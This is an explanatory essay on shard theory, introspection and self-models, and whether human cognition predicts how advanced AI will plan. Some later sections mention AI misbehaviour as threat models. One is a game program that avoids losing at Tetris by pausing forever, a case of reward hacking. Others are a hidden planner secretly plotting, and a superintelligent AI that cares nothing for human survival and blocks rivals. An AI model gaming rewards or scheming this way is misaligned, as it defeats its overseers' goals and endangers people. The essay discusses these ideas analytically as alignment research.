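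A neutral planner could have made that decision. Given a goal, such as finishing a good report without neglecting her friends, it predicts how each option would turn out and picks the one that serves the goal best. Her wish for company matters only because it is part of the goal, and the same planner would work equally well for someone who wanted something else.

In shard theory's account, no part of her is neutral. Her friends' smiles rewarded past decisions to go out, as in CHAI's example, and those rewards formed a shard that the text message now activates. The open document activates another shard, which teachers' praise may have strengthened years ago. Both shards affect what she thinks about as well as what she chooses. The first may prompt the idea of leaving at eight, and the second may cut short a daydream about the bar.

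Made-up numbers can illustrate how the shards might settle the matter. Each number is positive if a shard favours a plan and negative if it opposes it. Adding them up is a simplification, since Turner left open how shards resolve conflicts.

| Plan | Work shard | Friendship shard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | +5 | −1 | 4 |
| Work until eight, then go out | +2 | +1 | 3 |
| Go out now | −3 | +4 | 1 |

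Both descriptions fit her decision, her minute of thought, and her feeling of having weighed things up. Telling them apart would require changing the situation. Suppose she hears her friends laughing in the street but learns nothing new from it. If the sound doubles the strength of the friendship shard, the totals become 3, 4 and 5, and she goes out at once. A planner with a fixed goal would have no reason to change its decision. But a planner that took its goal from whichever desire was strongest at the time might also send her out, so her change of mind would be evidence against a fixed goal, but not against a general planner.

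A more informative test would be to ask her to plan an evening for a colleague whose tastes she knows well but doesn't share. If her planner is separate from her values, she should plan the colleague's evening about as well as she plans her own. If her planning consists of her own shards running in a loop, her plan should keep including things that have been rewarding for her and miss things that matter only to the colleague. Turner's version, in which shards use a general-purpose planner, could be consistent with either result.

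### The child who values working hard

The debate between Ruthenis and the defender took place below a post in which Turner imagined two versions of a child who has been goofing off at school. The first child cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. If he is clever enough, he will look for plans that fool her. The second child cares about working hard itself, so he has no reason to fool anyone, including himself. Turner argued that the second child's value doesn't have to be flawless, or active in every situation, for him to do well.

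Ruthenis thought this described most people well most of the time, but not people at their most effective. He imagined the second child during a pandemic. School moves online, and the child goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who never disciplines him. The classroom that activated his good habits is gone, and so are the distractions he had learned to resist, such as friends who talk about games. Instead there are cakes, the sound of the ocean and recorded lectures he can put off indefinitely.

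Ruthenis argued that if the child had only shards, he would get little done until he slowly formed new habits. But the child could make "working hard" his conscious goal on the first day, then predict what would distract him and invent a rule for avoiding each distraction, even if he had never met anything like it. Ruthenis called someone who only acts out learned responses a "shard-puppet", and thought people could learn to be more than that.

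The defender replied that the child doesn't escape his shards by doing this. Something in his brain has to favour adopting the goal, and something has to keep it in mind while his grandmother is baking. In the defender's view, these are circuits produced by innate wiring, past success at prediction and past reward, and a conscious goal depends on such circuits just as a habit does.

Ruthenis insisted that shards are "cut out of the loop". In an immature mind, shards give the planner its goals. In a mature mind, the planner has learned which goals it usually receives and supplies them itself. In his example, someone afraid of spiders bets that they can sleep in a haunted house. They never picture the night in detail, so the fear doesn't affect the decision, and they wake up with a spider on their nose. Someone who had consciously adopted "no spiders" as a rule would have checked the plan against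 it and turned down the bet.

The defender thought that a fear could spread to new situations without a separate planner, through what researchers call temporal-difference learning. In its standard form, the learner keeps an estimate V of the reward that lies ahead and updates it using the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, r is any reward during the step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The defender applied this to steps of thought. Suppose that V is 2 when the bet first comes up and −3 once the person has pictured the cobwebs. With no reward yet and no discounting, δ is −3 − 2 = −5, and the brain immediately weakens the thoughts that led to the plan. No actual spider is necessary.

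However, the person still has to think of spiders. The defender accepted this, and also that people can acquire a habit of checking their plans for spiders. But something has to make finding one unwelcome, and he thought it would be the same fear. Without it, the person would notice that the plan involved spiders and carry on.

This reply persuasively explains why people care about the results of their planning, but it doesn't explain how they plan. A hungry driver may ask a navigation program for the way to a bakery. Hunger explains why she chose a bakery, and perhaps why she opened the program, but the program can still find a route to anywhere. Learned circuits could likewise explain why the child adopts his goal and sticks to it, while a general planner works out how to achieve it. The reply therefore undermines Ruthenis's claim that mature minds bypass their shards, but it still allows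 for a general planner under the shards' control.

Ruthenis partly accepted the relocation. He suggested that mature agents might have a "meta-ish shard or group of shards" that bids on plans by predicting what the other shards will want, though he said he wasn't sure how it would arise. But he still thought that the search algorithm was fairly simple and roughly the same for every goal, with most of the complexity in the world model it searches. The defender thought that no such division exists, because the circuits for planning, social life and taste all drive one another.

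Neither Ruthenis nor the defender had evidence that could settle whether the planner is separate. The defender relied on his comparison with language models. Ruthenis said he was assuming fairly strongly that it is separate, and cited the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's model of consciousness and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. But that thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show whether a particular mind keeps its goals and its planner apart.

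His last argument was introspective. His shards didn't seem "legible" to him in the way that his past thoughts or his theories about his shards did. Many people would recognise this, since urges often arise without an explanation. But some of a single network's activity might be open to introspection while the rest is not, so his observation doesn't imply two separate mechanisms.

### First-person evidence for shards

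The parent in Turner's Napoleon example, who claimed to love their child unconditionally, also relies on first-person judgment. When the parent imagines the changed child, they predict a future feeling instead of reporting a present one, and they could be wrong about both.

The example also confuses two meanings of "unconditional". Turner's parent realises that their love isn't active in "literally all mental contexts". That is true of any parent who is asleep or concentrating on something else, but it doesn't show that their love depends on what the child is like. Researchers could investigate which changes in a child would end a parent's love without relying on introspection, by studying families in which a brain injury has drastically altered a child's personality.

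Other examples also come from introspection. Turner wrote that if he were choosing between three research directions and happened to be grumpy when he considered the second, he might not pursue it. He was also "pretty confident" that nothing in his brain computes a definitive version of his values, though he could not have observed this. One of his favourite moments in developing the theory was when he stopped seeing himself as a black box that optimizes some complicated objective and began to see all his aspirations as products of past reinforcement. The defender went further, suggesting that the thought "Oh, that idea is actually pretty good!" is roughly what a positive δ, a learning signal, feels like.

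Shard theorists are therefore open to some of the same doubts as Ruthenis, but they don't contradict themselves, because they never ruled out first-person evidence. The woman at her desk can truthfully report that she feels drawn to her friends, which is a content report. The claim that a shard is drawing her is about process, and shard theorists can support it with the theory of learning instead of the feeling. Without their first-person examples, they would still have a case that rewards create context-dependent influences, but much less support for the further claim that an adult's planning is inseparable from those influences.

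Pope had a more cautious view of introspection. Before the series appeared, he suggested that a person has no single true version of a value, only a distribution of versions, and that each act of introspection samples one of them. Someone who asked herself every day how much her work mattered would then get different answers without being mistaken. Suppose her answers on a ten-point scale are normally distributed around 6, with a standard deviation of 2. About a third of them would be below 4 or above 8. The average of sixteen independent answers would have a standard error of only 2/√16 = 0.5, but if she gave them all at her desk, that average might be a poor guide to what she values elsewhere. Pope's account could also explain why two honest people disagree about whether their values are constant, if one of them usually reflects in the same circumstances.

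### Acting against one's own shards

Ruthenis's better argument concerns what people can do once they have noticed an urge. Defending the model in *Value Formation*, he described a camper in an unfamiliar forest who hears a crunching sound at night and is suddenly on guard without knowing why. If an animal then attacks, the camper can work out what triggered the alarm and put it into words. Next time they can avoid camping beside a waterfall, where they wouldn't hear anything coming. They can also warn their child, who has never had the experience, or apply the lesson by analogy to a dispute in a bureaucracy. Ruthenis thought the original shard couldn't do any of this, except perhaps by having the camper vividly imagine the scene, which would be a very slow way to plan.

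This argument rests on behavior anyone can observe, such as where the camper pitches the tent or whether the child follows the advice, rather than on how reflection feels. This behavior shows that people can turn a reaction into knowledge and use it in places where the reaction would never have occurred. A mind made only of rules like "if you see candy, reach for it" couldn't do that. But shard theorists already allow for a model of the world and a learned planner, and they would add that the child has to trust the parent or fear the animal before the advice makes any difference.

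Ruthenis also imagined someone trapped in a totalitarian state. If they value their life above all, they can work out which values the authorities want to see and display only those, regardless of their natural responses. They don't need a ready-made shard for every occasion. A shard theorist could answer that the wish to survive is a strong shard that uses the planner to suppress the others. Ruthenis acknowledged that a deep trauma or love for a child could make the pretence fail, and that none of his examples was conclusive.

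Turner treats choosing what to think next as a decision like any other, so shards steer it too. He described a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If the man knows this about himself, his other values will keep him away from the house and lead him to try to get rid of the problem. Those values are also shards, so the abusive shard is being overridden by other shards.

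Ruthenis thinks that as people keep reflecting, "avoid ambushes" becomes "avoid death", which then combines with caring for loved ones and providing for the tribe to form something like "human prosperity", and that this merging continues until one goal covers everything. The defender doubts that values would push people in this direction. He points out that someone who values time with their family is unlikely to first spend several years working out a complete ranking of possible worlds.

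However, if every act of self-control counts as one shard outweighing another, no such act can be evidence against shard theory. Ruthenis's proposal that people always pursue satisfaction with life has the same problem. Shard theorists can avoid it by predicting, from someone's history of rewards, which shard will prevail. The defender agreed with Ruthenis that the theory makes one general prediction of this kind, that values formed early should outlast those formed later.

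In 2024 ErisApprentice compared the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience, in a post also titled *Shard Theory*. ErisApprentice found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles some known types of learning, such as conditioning, but that the theory doesn't address top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For example, someone who learns that a favourite brand uses forced labour may immediately stop liking it in every shop, without a bad experience in any of them. This criticism is close to Ruthenis's objection, but it doesn't require anyone to report what reflection is like.

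### Later changes to the theory

In early comments, Pope described shards as dense regions in a distribution of agent-like computations, each carrying out certain values. In the more modest published theory, shards are "not full subagents". One alignment researcher later objected to this modesty, complaining that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", but mostly a restatement of the common assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics. He thought its proponents were so keen to rebut the picture of a rational maximizer that they neglected the most interesting question, how simple heuristics combine into larger parts that pursue goals.

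Another commenter agreed that the theory had "a big hole in the middle". It begins with rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents. The original question of how agents arise from heuristics is still unanswered, and now applies to the shards inside the head.

Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. But he thought the common assumption was about a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas he had in mind heuristics that link together and gradually build up intelligence. He didn't publish a revised theory. He wrote that he had become stuck and burned out before getting beyond the "101-level content", and that further theory seemed less important while he hadn't confirmed some of his basic suspicions. He turned to experiments instead, and later reported evidence of several context-dependent shards in a network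 that had learned to solve mazes.

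## Why a mind might seem to contain one planner when it does not

Shard theory can be hard to accept because a person's planning seems to be done by one thing, the person. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a brain, traces this impression to the brain's model of itself. He set out the idea in *Intuitive Self-Models*, a series of eight posts from 2024 that he revised in 2026.

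### How a brain comes to model itself

Byrnes starts from the premise that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, constantly learns to predict what will happen next. This gives people models of trucks, shoes and birds. The cortex also has to predict which ideas will come to mind, and these depend partly on the brain itself. A baby can learn that looking at a street brings cars to mind, but an adult may think of a car because he wants to go for a drive, which no model of streets will predict. The brain therefore also learns a model of its own workings, or self-model. This model will last if it predicts well, even if it is wrong about the mechanism, just as people can predict sunsets while believing that the sun goes round the Earth.

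In *The Active Self* (2024), the third post, Byrnes explains how this learning could produce an imagined decision-maker. A rock soon stops surprising anyone who handles it. Television static is unpredictable in detail, but nobody cares about the details. A live mouse holds people's attention and keeps surprising them. Byrnes thinks people treat their surprise as a property of the mouse, much as they treat funniness as a property of a joke. If the surprising movements tend to lead to the same result, people say the creature wants it. For example, someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict the exact path of his hand, but can predict that the coffee will reach his mouth.

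A toddler who has learned to see others this way can apply the same model to her own mind. The idea of a biscuit appeals to her, and ideas about how to get one follow. She can't predict those ideas, but they tend to end with a biscuit. Her brain explains this as it explained the mouse, by supposing that something inside her wants biscuits. Byrnes calls this supposed thing the Active Self. People credit it with their deliberate decisions, but not with blurting something out.

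Byrnes holds that nothing in the brain corresponds to the Active Self. In his view, deciding and planning are real, but the Active Self is one learned concept among many, about as basic to the brain's algorithms as the concept of Taylor Swift.

### The apparent monopoly on planning

The Active Self would be a poor explanation if people often caught themselves making elaborate plans for things they didn't want. In the final post, *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), Byrnes explains why they rarely do. He distinguishes the thought of a goal, G, from the thought of oneself pursuing it, S(G). Someone trying to quit smoking finds the thought of a cigarette appealing, but not the thought of himself smoking. An appealing thought sets off a search for ways to make it happen, while an unappealing one tends to end the line of thinking that led to it.

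A simple plan can succeed before S(G) comes up. In Byrnes's example, the cigarette is at the bottom of the smoker's father's bag. The smoker empties the bag, takes the cigarette and puts everything else back. That took planning, yet he might say he did it without thinking.

A more sophisticated plan for getting a cigarette has to take into account the mind of the smoker, who is trying to quit. He might reason that his commitment to quitting is in the way, and that the smell of smoke at his friend Jo's house would help him overcome it. But this plan is about himself, so it makes him think of himself smoking. He dislikes that thought, so the plan loses its appeal and he may stop looking for a cigarette.

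Long, elaborate planning therefore tends to continue only when the person likes the thought of pursuing the goal. People also attribute those goals to the Active Self, so it seems to do all the sophisticated planning. The pattern is real, but Byrnes attributes both the elaborate planning and the sense of wanting the result to the appeal of S(G).

Introspection adds a bias, which Byrnes compares to checking whether a refrigerator's light is always on by opening the door. Examining one's own planning brings up S(G), which stops planning towards unwelcome goals. Suppose that 30 of someone's 100 episodes of planning serve urges they would disown, and that introspection stops 27 of those before they notice them. They will observe 70 episodes that serve goals they endorse and 3 that don't, and conclude that about 96 percent of their planning serves goals they endorse, when the true figure is 70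 percent.

Byrnes explains self-control in the same way. Someone in bed wants to catch a train, but the pillow is soft. Both thoughts are appealing, and each can prompt planning, one for getting up and the other for finding an excuse to stay. Only the planning for getting up can easily include tricks that involve the person's own mind, such as promising themselves a caffe mocha at the station. Willpower is another such trick, in which they keep the thought of getting up so firmly in mind that the thought of the pillow can't displace it. Byrnes suggests that willpower often fails because people innately dislike controlling their attention, though he doesn't think anyone has tested this by looking for the brain signal it would require.

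The pillow and cigarette examples are first-person too, so they can't establish that Byrnes is right. But if a mind could plausibly produce the impression of a single planner without containing one, that is enough to cast doubt on the impression.

### People with other self-models

Byrnes cites experienced meditators who report no sense of agency and feel that they are watching life unfold. Many of them were still energetically writing books or pursuing tenure. If the Active Self did the planning, losing their sense of having one should have made them plan much less.

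He makes similar points about three other groups. People under hypnosis obey for much the same reasons that others follow someone they admire. People with dissociative identity disorder, whose self-models contain several selves, switch between them much as others change moods. And someone who obeys a hallucinated voice is doing roughly what other people do when they say to themselves, in inner speech, that a party is dull and then leave.

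Byrnes concludes that self-models affect motivation less than people expect. They still have some effect because they change which thoughts bring up which others. The idea of driving to the beach may lose its appeal once it brings traffic to mind. Similarly, someone with dissociative identity disorder may make a promise as one self and forget it as another, because the memory is tied to the first self.

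The meditators are the most useful of these cases because anyone can check whether they wrote a book. Their cases suggest that people can continue to plan after they lose the impression of a planner. However, a finished book doesn't show whether its author plans as well as before, and only the meditators can report that their sense of agency is missing.

### What a report of one planner is worth

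How much a report should persuade anyone depends on how often people would give it if it were false. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 95 percent of minds with a single planner would report having one, and that 90 percent of minds without one would report the same. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that a mind has a single planner, and then hears the report, should update to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

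The report has moved them by about one percentage point. If only 30 percent of minds without a single planner would report one, the same calculation gives 0.76. The table also shows the result if the person denies having a single planner.

| Minds without a single planner that would report one | Confidence after a report of one planner | Confidence after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
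| 30% | 76% | 7% |

Even if every mind with a single planner reported having one, the figure in the first row would rise only from 51 to 53 percent.

Asking more people may not help much either. Ten reports with independent errors would raise the 51 percent to about 63 percent. But people who grow up together probably learn similar self-models, so their errors won't be independent. Byrnes points out that most of his readers feel their Active Self to be in their heads, while the Roman poet Lucretius placed the mind in the middle of the chest. Even if many Romans had agreed with him, their reports would not have been independent evidence about anatomy.

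Byrnes's account gives a reason to think the true situation is closer to the first row, but it doesn't give the number. Measuring that number would require a group of people already known to lack a single planner, and nobody knows how to assemble such a group.

An introspective report that barely supports a single planner isn't evidence against one. Someone who was already 80 percent confident in a single planner, because people can do such a variety of jobs, would be about 81 percent confident after hearing the report.

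### Planning without the Active Self

Byrnes's account of motivation includes plenty of planning. Some learned heuristics bring thoughts to mind, and others determine how appealing each thought is. The brain keeps the appealing thoughts and discards the rest, so it moves towards plans that seem likely to make appealing things happen. Where most people would say "I want to go to the zoo", Byrnes prefers to say that the idea of going to the zoo is motivating.

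This process could still be general-purpose search. Any appealing idea, such as a zoo, a cigarette or a train, can set it off, so it also seems retargetable. Byrnes even thinks people can plan for two contradictory goals by switching back and forth between them. But his account has no separate goal slot. The goal is whatever idea currently appeals to the person, and the heuristics that suggest ways to reach it may serve some goals much better than others.

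His argument against the Active Self also doesn't rule out a single planner. He defines the Active Self as a root cause, meaning that nothing else causes its choices. A planner whose choices were caused by hunger, habit and past rewards would not be an Active Self, even if a person had exactly one. People could therefore be right that they have one planner, even if they are wrong to think it is in charge.

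Byrnes thinks an inaccurate self-model might even be useful for alignment. If an AI learned one like ours and watched a video of Alice helping Bob, researchers might find the structure that represents one person helping another, replace Alice with the AI's Active Self and Bob with its supervisor, and make the resulting thought appealing to the AI. This method would change what the AI finds motivating, whereas Wentworth proposed giving a planner a new goal. Byrnes warns that a lot could still go wrong.

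### Byrnes's case for dangerous AI

Byrnes is more pessimistic than most researchers about future AI, for reasons that don't depend on the Active Self. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicted a new kind of AI that would use the same algorithmic tricks that let humans invent science and carry out large projects. Without new safety techniques, he expects it to pursue its goals without caring whether people live or die.

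He argues that a brain-like AI trained by reinforcement learning would act skilfully because its actions were part of an explicit plan, and would want to carry out that plan because of the rewards it had received. By contrast, he thinks the language models of 2025 got most of their abilities from imitating human text, so their apparent kindness was usually genuine.

Programmers would also have to write the reward function in code, and the AI's desires would follow that code even where it failed to capture what the programmers meant. One game-playing program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Finally, a brain-like AI would keep learning as it worked, so its good intentions might not last.

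In this argument, introspection mostly reassures people falsely. They know from their own experience and from watching others that kindness is usually sincere, so they expect a kind-seeming AI to be sincere too. Byrnes attributes human sincerity to innate social drives that an AI would lack unless someone worked out how to build them in. He imagines an observer without such drives who sees a man queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but feels no pity if the man looks sad and no wish to fit in.

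Byrnes's argument doesn't require a wrapper-mind either. He expects a superintelligent AI to care about some distant outcomes, but thinks it could also care about how it behaves, as people do when they want to be good friends. He is confident that an AI equal to a million sped-up copies of John von Neumann could prevent any rival from ever being built, even though von Neumann wasn't single-minded about outcomes. The argument relies on powerful planning, and Byrnes cites human achievements as evidence that brains can do it.

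### Finding parts instead of a planner

Some people find several agents when they introspect. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, described the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he contrasted this with a "classical" picture in which a person has goals and pursues them however they believe is best.

One of his sources was Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that divides the mind into parts resembling subpersonalities. At first it sounded fake to him, and he recalled in *Sequence introduction* that he had a strong sense that "my mind isn't split into parts like that". According to *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, he kept dismissing the theory until he attended a training course in 2018. He came to find it very effective. In *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"*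 (2022), he described the parts as more than a metaphor but less literal than the therapy's books suggest.

The man therefore gave opposite accounts of his own mind. Practice may have helped him notice something that was already there, or the therapy may have taught him a new way to describe what he had always experienced. The therapy's effectiveness doesn't show which happened, since a description can help people without being accurate. Byrnes's theory allows for either kind of report, because a brain can learn a self-model with one self or with several active selves.

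In the table above, a denial of having one planner is more informative than a report of having one. This depends on the assumption that people with a single planner rarely deny having one, and therapy could make them deny it more often. If therapy led 60 percent of people with a single planner and 70 percent of people without one to report having parts, such a report would lower confidence that a person has a single planner only from 50 percent to 46 percent.

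A person who accurately reports having parts might still have only one planner. In his short definition of subagents, Sotala allows that the parts may be passive, as when they are different sets of beliefs that the same system consults one at a time. Someone who says that part of her wants to go out might have a single planner that is using one set of beliefs now and will use another in a minute.

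If the parts of a mind have their own preferences, it is harder to explain how people manage to be consistent. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* points out that many ways of combining agents' preferences fail to produce a consistent ranking.

| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Work | Friends | Sleep |
| B | Friends | Sleep | Work |
| C | Sleep | Work | Friends |

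Two of the three subagents prefer work to friends, two prefer friends to sleep, and two prefer sleep to work. If they decided by majority vote, the person would have circular preferences, like the victim of a money pump. People sometimes dither like this, but they usually settle on something. A theory of subagents has to explain how, which the sense of having parts doesn't do.

### A defence of careful introspection

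Introspection can also make people more optimistic about AI. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), Sotala suggested that people have an innate motivation to see those they care about get what they want. He thought it works by simulating the other person and taking pleasure in their imagined satisfaction. Dolls didn't interest him, but he was happy to hear that a friend who collected them had a new one, because he could imagine her enjoying it. People already run such simulations to get through a trip to the grocery store without upsetting anyone, so he thought caring might need only a small addition to this ability. An AI able to understand what people want might then be fairly easy to make kind.

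A commenter with experience of both language models and introspection agreed that it didn't seem very hard to make something that cares about others. Another commenter reported a voice in their head "screaming" that human phenomenology, or what experience is like, is not reliable evidence about AI, because complex built-in circuitry outside people's awareness makes kindness feel simple. The first commenter strongly disagreed, saying that kindness seems complicated only because people don't introspect hard enough, and that Buddhists learned a great deal of psychology just by paying close attention to their own minds.

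The commenter with the voice proposed a better test: writing kindness as a program and seeing how long it is. They guessed that an adult brain might hold hundreds of terabytes of information. If 0.01 percent of even 100 terabytes concerned kindness and similar traits, that would be 10 gigabytes. But in *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes guessed that the genome builds in compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Both guesses could be right, because the first covers everything a kind adult has learned and the second covers only the innate drive behind that learning. Kindness might feel equally simple whether the program was long or short.

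Byrnes also replied directly to Sotala that an advanced AI would understand the words "not killing everyone", so by the same reasoning it would take only a small addition to make the AI value that. He thought this addition was the hard part, because nobody knows what it is or whether it would still work in unfamiliar situations.

A participant with a 25-year career in cognitive psychology and neuroscience gave introspection a more careful defence. They had relied on it heavily and believed that taking it seriously had given them an edge. This is plausible, because a researcher who notices something odd in their own thinking may form a hypothesis that others lack, and can then test it on people who have never heard of it. But they didn't think introspection reveals where motivations originally come from, and they believed that humans have powerful instincts that language models don't share.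 On AI, then, they largely agreed with the voice.

Training could make reports of a single planner better evidence if it made false ones rarer. If practised observers without a single planner reported one 30 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, their reports would belong in the second row of the table. But training often comes with a theory. *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending* connects Sotala's model to a meditation manual that describes consciousness as a series of discrete moments. A reader who meditates with the manual for a year and then observes discrete moments may have become more perceptive, or may have learned to expect them. Experimenters can tell which only if they can check the person's reports independently.

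Byrnes himself uses reports from people with unusual self-models. He thinks that human social instincts depend largely on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and brain scans can't show what those in the hypothalamus are doing. These reports are among the few clues he has. For example, some people say that they identify with a universal consciousness, but they still want their ordinary selves to be admired. Byrnes can use this to narrow down how the drive to be admired works without accepting their description of who they are.

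## Whether conclusions about human minds carry over to AI

Even someone who knew exactly how people plan would need a reason to expect machines to plan the same way. Thane Ruthenis offered one in December 2023, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person. He wrote that people fear systems that can model the world, plot in secret and carry out their plots. Humans and some human groups are the only known systems that can do this, so he considered them the only relevant evidence about how a dangerous AI would think.

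### An argument that runs both ways

Ruthenis was replying to researchers whose study of language models had made them optimistic. They saw no sign that the models contained a hidden planner pursuing its own goals, and they thought training would not produce one. Ruthenis drew a different conclusion, although he agreed with them on both points. He even wrote that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without creating something that would plot to end the world.

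| | Optimists | Ruthenis |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Language models have no hidden planner | Language models have no hidden planner |
| Added premise | General AI will work like language models | General intelligence requires a hidden planner |
| Conclusion | General AI will have no hidden planner | Language models are not generally intelligent |

In his view, the limits that make the models safe also stop them from making great discoveries. A developer who removes those limits to get the discoveries will also remove the safety, perhaps without noticing.

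Ruthenis bases his added premise on human beings. Part of his support is behavioural, since people plot against each other and he thinks cleverer people do it better. He also appeals to introspection. He asked why anyone should assume that researchers had already worked out how cognition operates, when their descriptions of AI don't seem to match "how human cognition feels from the inside". A commenter asked him for a prediction about everyday thinking that others could check. Ruthenis admitted that most of his predictions began with how thinking feels and were hard to verify. His example was that people can find their way around unfamiliar environments without experience, which he thought shard theory would not predict. He added that this hadn't persuaded anyone who wasn't already inclined to agree.

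The inversion is valid, but its effect depends on what someone believed beforehand. Let H be the claim that general intelligence requires a hidden planner, and L the claim that current methods lead to general intelligence. Suppose the lack of a hidden planner in today's models shows that H and L can't both be true. Two people who had treated H and L as independent should then revise their beliefs as follows.

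| | H before | H after | L before | L after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone inclined to agree with Ruthenis | 80% | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| Someone inclined to disagree | 20% | 11% | 50% | 44% |

The first person mostly gives up on language models, and the second hardly changes their mind about them. But Ruthenis doesn't mention that the first person should also become less confident that general intelligence requires a hidden planner. If their 80 percent came largely from what thinking feels like, so did their pessimism about language models.

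H and L could also both be true if the planner appears only in later models. A model might also plan openly, by reasoning in the text it writes. One commenter on the post saw about a 15 percent chance that AI will be able to automate research but unable to do any serious planning in the single pass that produces each word. Another thought the chance was much higher, because they could imagine excellent researchers who think almost entirely in inner speech and would be terrible schemers if they had to scheme without it. This argument is also based on what human thinking is like, but it leads to the opposite conclusion from Ruthenis's.

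Ruthenis accepted that such a system was conceivable but expected it to need too much computing power. He also narrowed his thesis to the claim that what current models do within a single pass may leave out something essential to general intelligence. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that a system that uses these models to write out its reasoning and read it back must lack general intelligence.

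### Turner's demand for a shared mechanism

Alex Turner objected that the older arguments about AI risk concern systems that have never existed and might never exist, and asked why anyone should expect future AI to have the properties those arguments assume. Ruthenis said he was generalising from humans, and from the idealised agents that humans resemble when they are most effective, rather than speculating from first principles. He thought the burden of proof was on critics to show that a powerful AI would lack the threatening properties of humans.

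Turner replied that people could also generalise from the fact that humans "tend not to destroy the world and tend to care about other humans", which would suggest that powerful AI will be fairly benign. Since evidence about humans can support opposite forecasts, choosing between them needs further justification. Turner holds that an analogy is reliable only if the two systems share a causal mechanism that produces the outcome of interest.

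His example was a spring and an analog computer, which can simulate the spring because similar equations govern both. A simple electrical circuit shows how this works. Without friction or electrical resistance, the equations are

m·x″ = −k·x (weight on a spring)

L·q″ = −(1/C)·q (coil and capacitor)

where x is how far the weight is from its resting position, m is its mass and k is the stiffness of the spring. In the circuit, q is the electric charge, L is the inductance of the coil and C is the capacitance. The double prime marks acceleration, or the corresponding rate of change for charge. Apart from the letters, the two equations are the same. Making the spring four times as stiff doubles the frequency at which the weight bounces, so an engineer can predict that cutting the capacitance to a quarter will double the frequency of the circuit. But if someone stretches the spring too far, it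 stays stretched. The equations don't cover that, so it would be a mistake to expect anything similar from the circuit.

Turner believed that shard theory had a shared mechanism of this kind. Brains and artificial networks both start out roughly random and learn through local updates, so he expected context-dependent influences in both. He couldn't find such a mechanism in Ruthenis's argument. He granted that a smart system with goals could do terrible things, but asked how anyone knew that an AI would represent goals internally and connect them across contexts so that it reliably pursued the same ends over time.

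This is a reasonable test, and shard theory only partly passes it. A shared way of learning is a reason to expect context-dependent influences in AI, but not any particular influence, such as kindness. Turner's benign forecast is no better supported, and he was using it to show how arbitrary such generalisations are. Also, almost nobody in history has been able to destroy the world, so the fact that people haven't done so is little evidence of what they would have done with the power.

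Ruthenis came closer to naming a mechanism in a discussion with another commenter, who had pointed out that people with different values deal with each other peacefully far more often than violently. Ruthenis wanted to count only first encounters between groups with different values, which have often led to war and genocide. He thought people learn tolerance as children, when others correct them. He wrote that an AI is more like a child who grows up alone in an apartment, with books and television shows that its developers picked, and then suddenly receives godlike power. If this explanation is right, an AI that nobody corrects during training will be intolerant. But developers do correct their models, for example by having people rate the answers. Experiments could investigate whether such training resembles a human upbringing in the ways that matter.

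Another commenter on the post argued that brains and artificial networks already share the important mechanism, a simple learning algorithm that becomes capable at scale. This commenter thought a mouse brain has all the main components of a human one. Ruthenis didn't dispute that the algorithm might be simple, but asked what it learns, since people who grasp addition haven't memorised every sum. The commenter answered that most people memorise a small table of single-digit sums and a procedure for longer numbers. A table of 100 sums and a rule for carrying are enough to add any of the 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000. So one learning algorithm can acquire either a list of answers or a general procedure, depending on its experience and architecture. We therefore can't conclude that two systems will both acquire a general planner just because they learn in similar ways.

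### Choosing a class of systems

In his last reply to Turner, Ruthenis said the two camps had about the same amount of evidence. He argued that each generalises from what might be the wrong class of systems, humans in his case and language models in Turner's. Each also relies on an ambitious theory that isn't rigorous, his on something based on coherence theorems and Turner's on shard theory. Ruthenis thought nobody could say which camp was right until researchers had studied an actual AGI or had a formal theory of how one would think.

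He saw this uncertainty as a reason for caution and wanted developers to prove that a larger or redesigned model would not be deadly before testing it. Turner thought this bar was far too high, although he put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5 to 15 percent. He expected the danger to come from software that people build around models to make them pursue goals, rather than from secret plotting inside a model. These explanations call for different precautions, so the choice of analogy affects what to do even among people who agree that the risk is serious.

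The evidence isn't quite as balanced as Ruthenis suggested. People can certainly do general reasoning, while in 2023 it was doubtful that any language model could. But researchers can inspect a language model's internals, alter them and retrain the model on different data, none of which they can do with a person. And if the two sides do have equal evidence, Ruthenis has no more reason than Turner to be confident about whether general intelligence comes with scheming.

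One commenter objected to the phrase "nearly no data" with a thought experiment. Suppose that people feared an alien invasion, and scientists caught an animal from the aliens' planet that was as clever as a chimpanzee and would happily summarise novels and follow instructions. The commenter thought this would be a considerable relief. Ruthenis compared this situation to a tribe adopting a stray puppy from a nearby technological civilisation. The tribe can't learn from the puppy's loyalty whether the civilisation plans to wipe them out.

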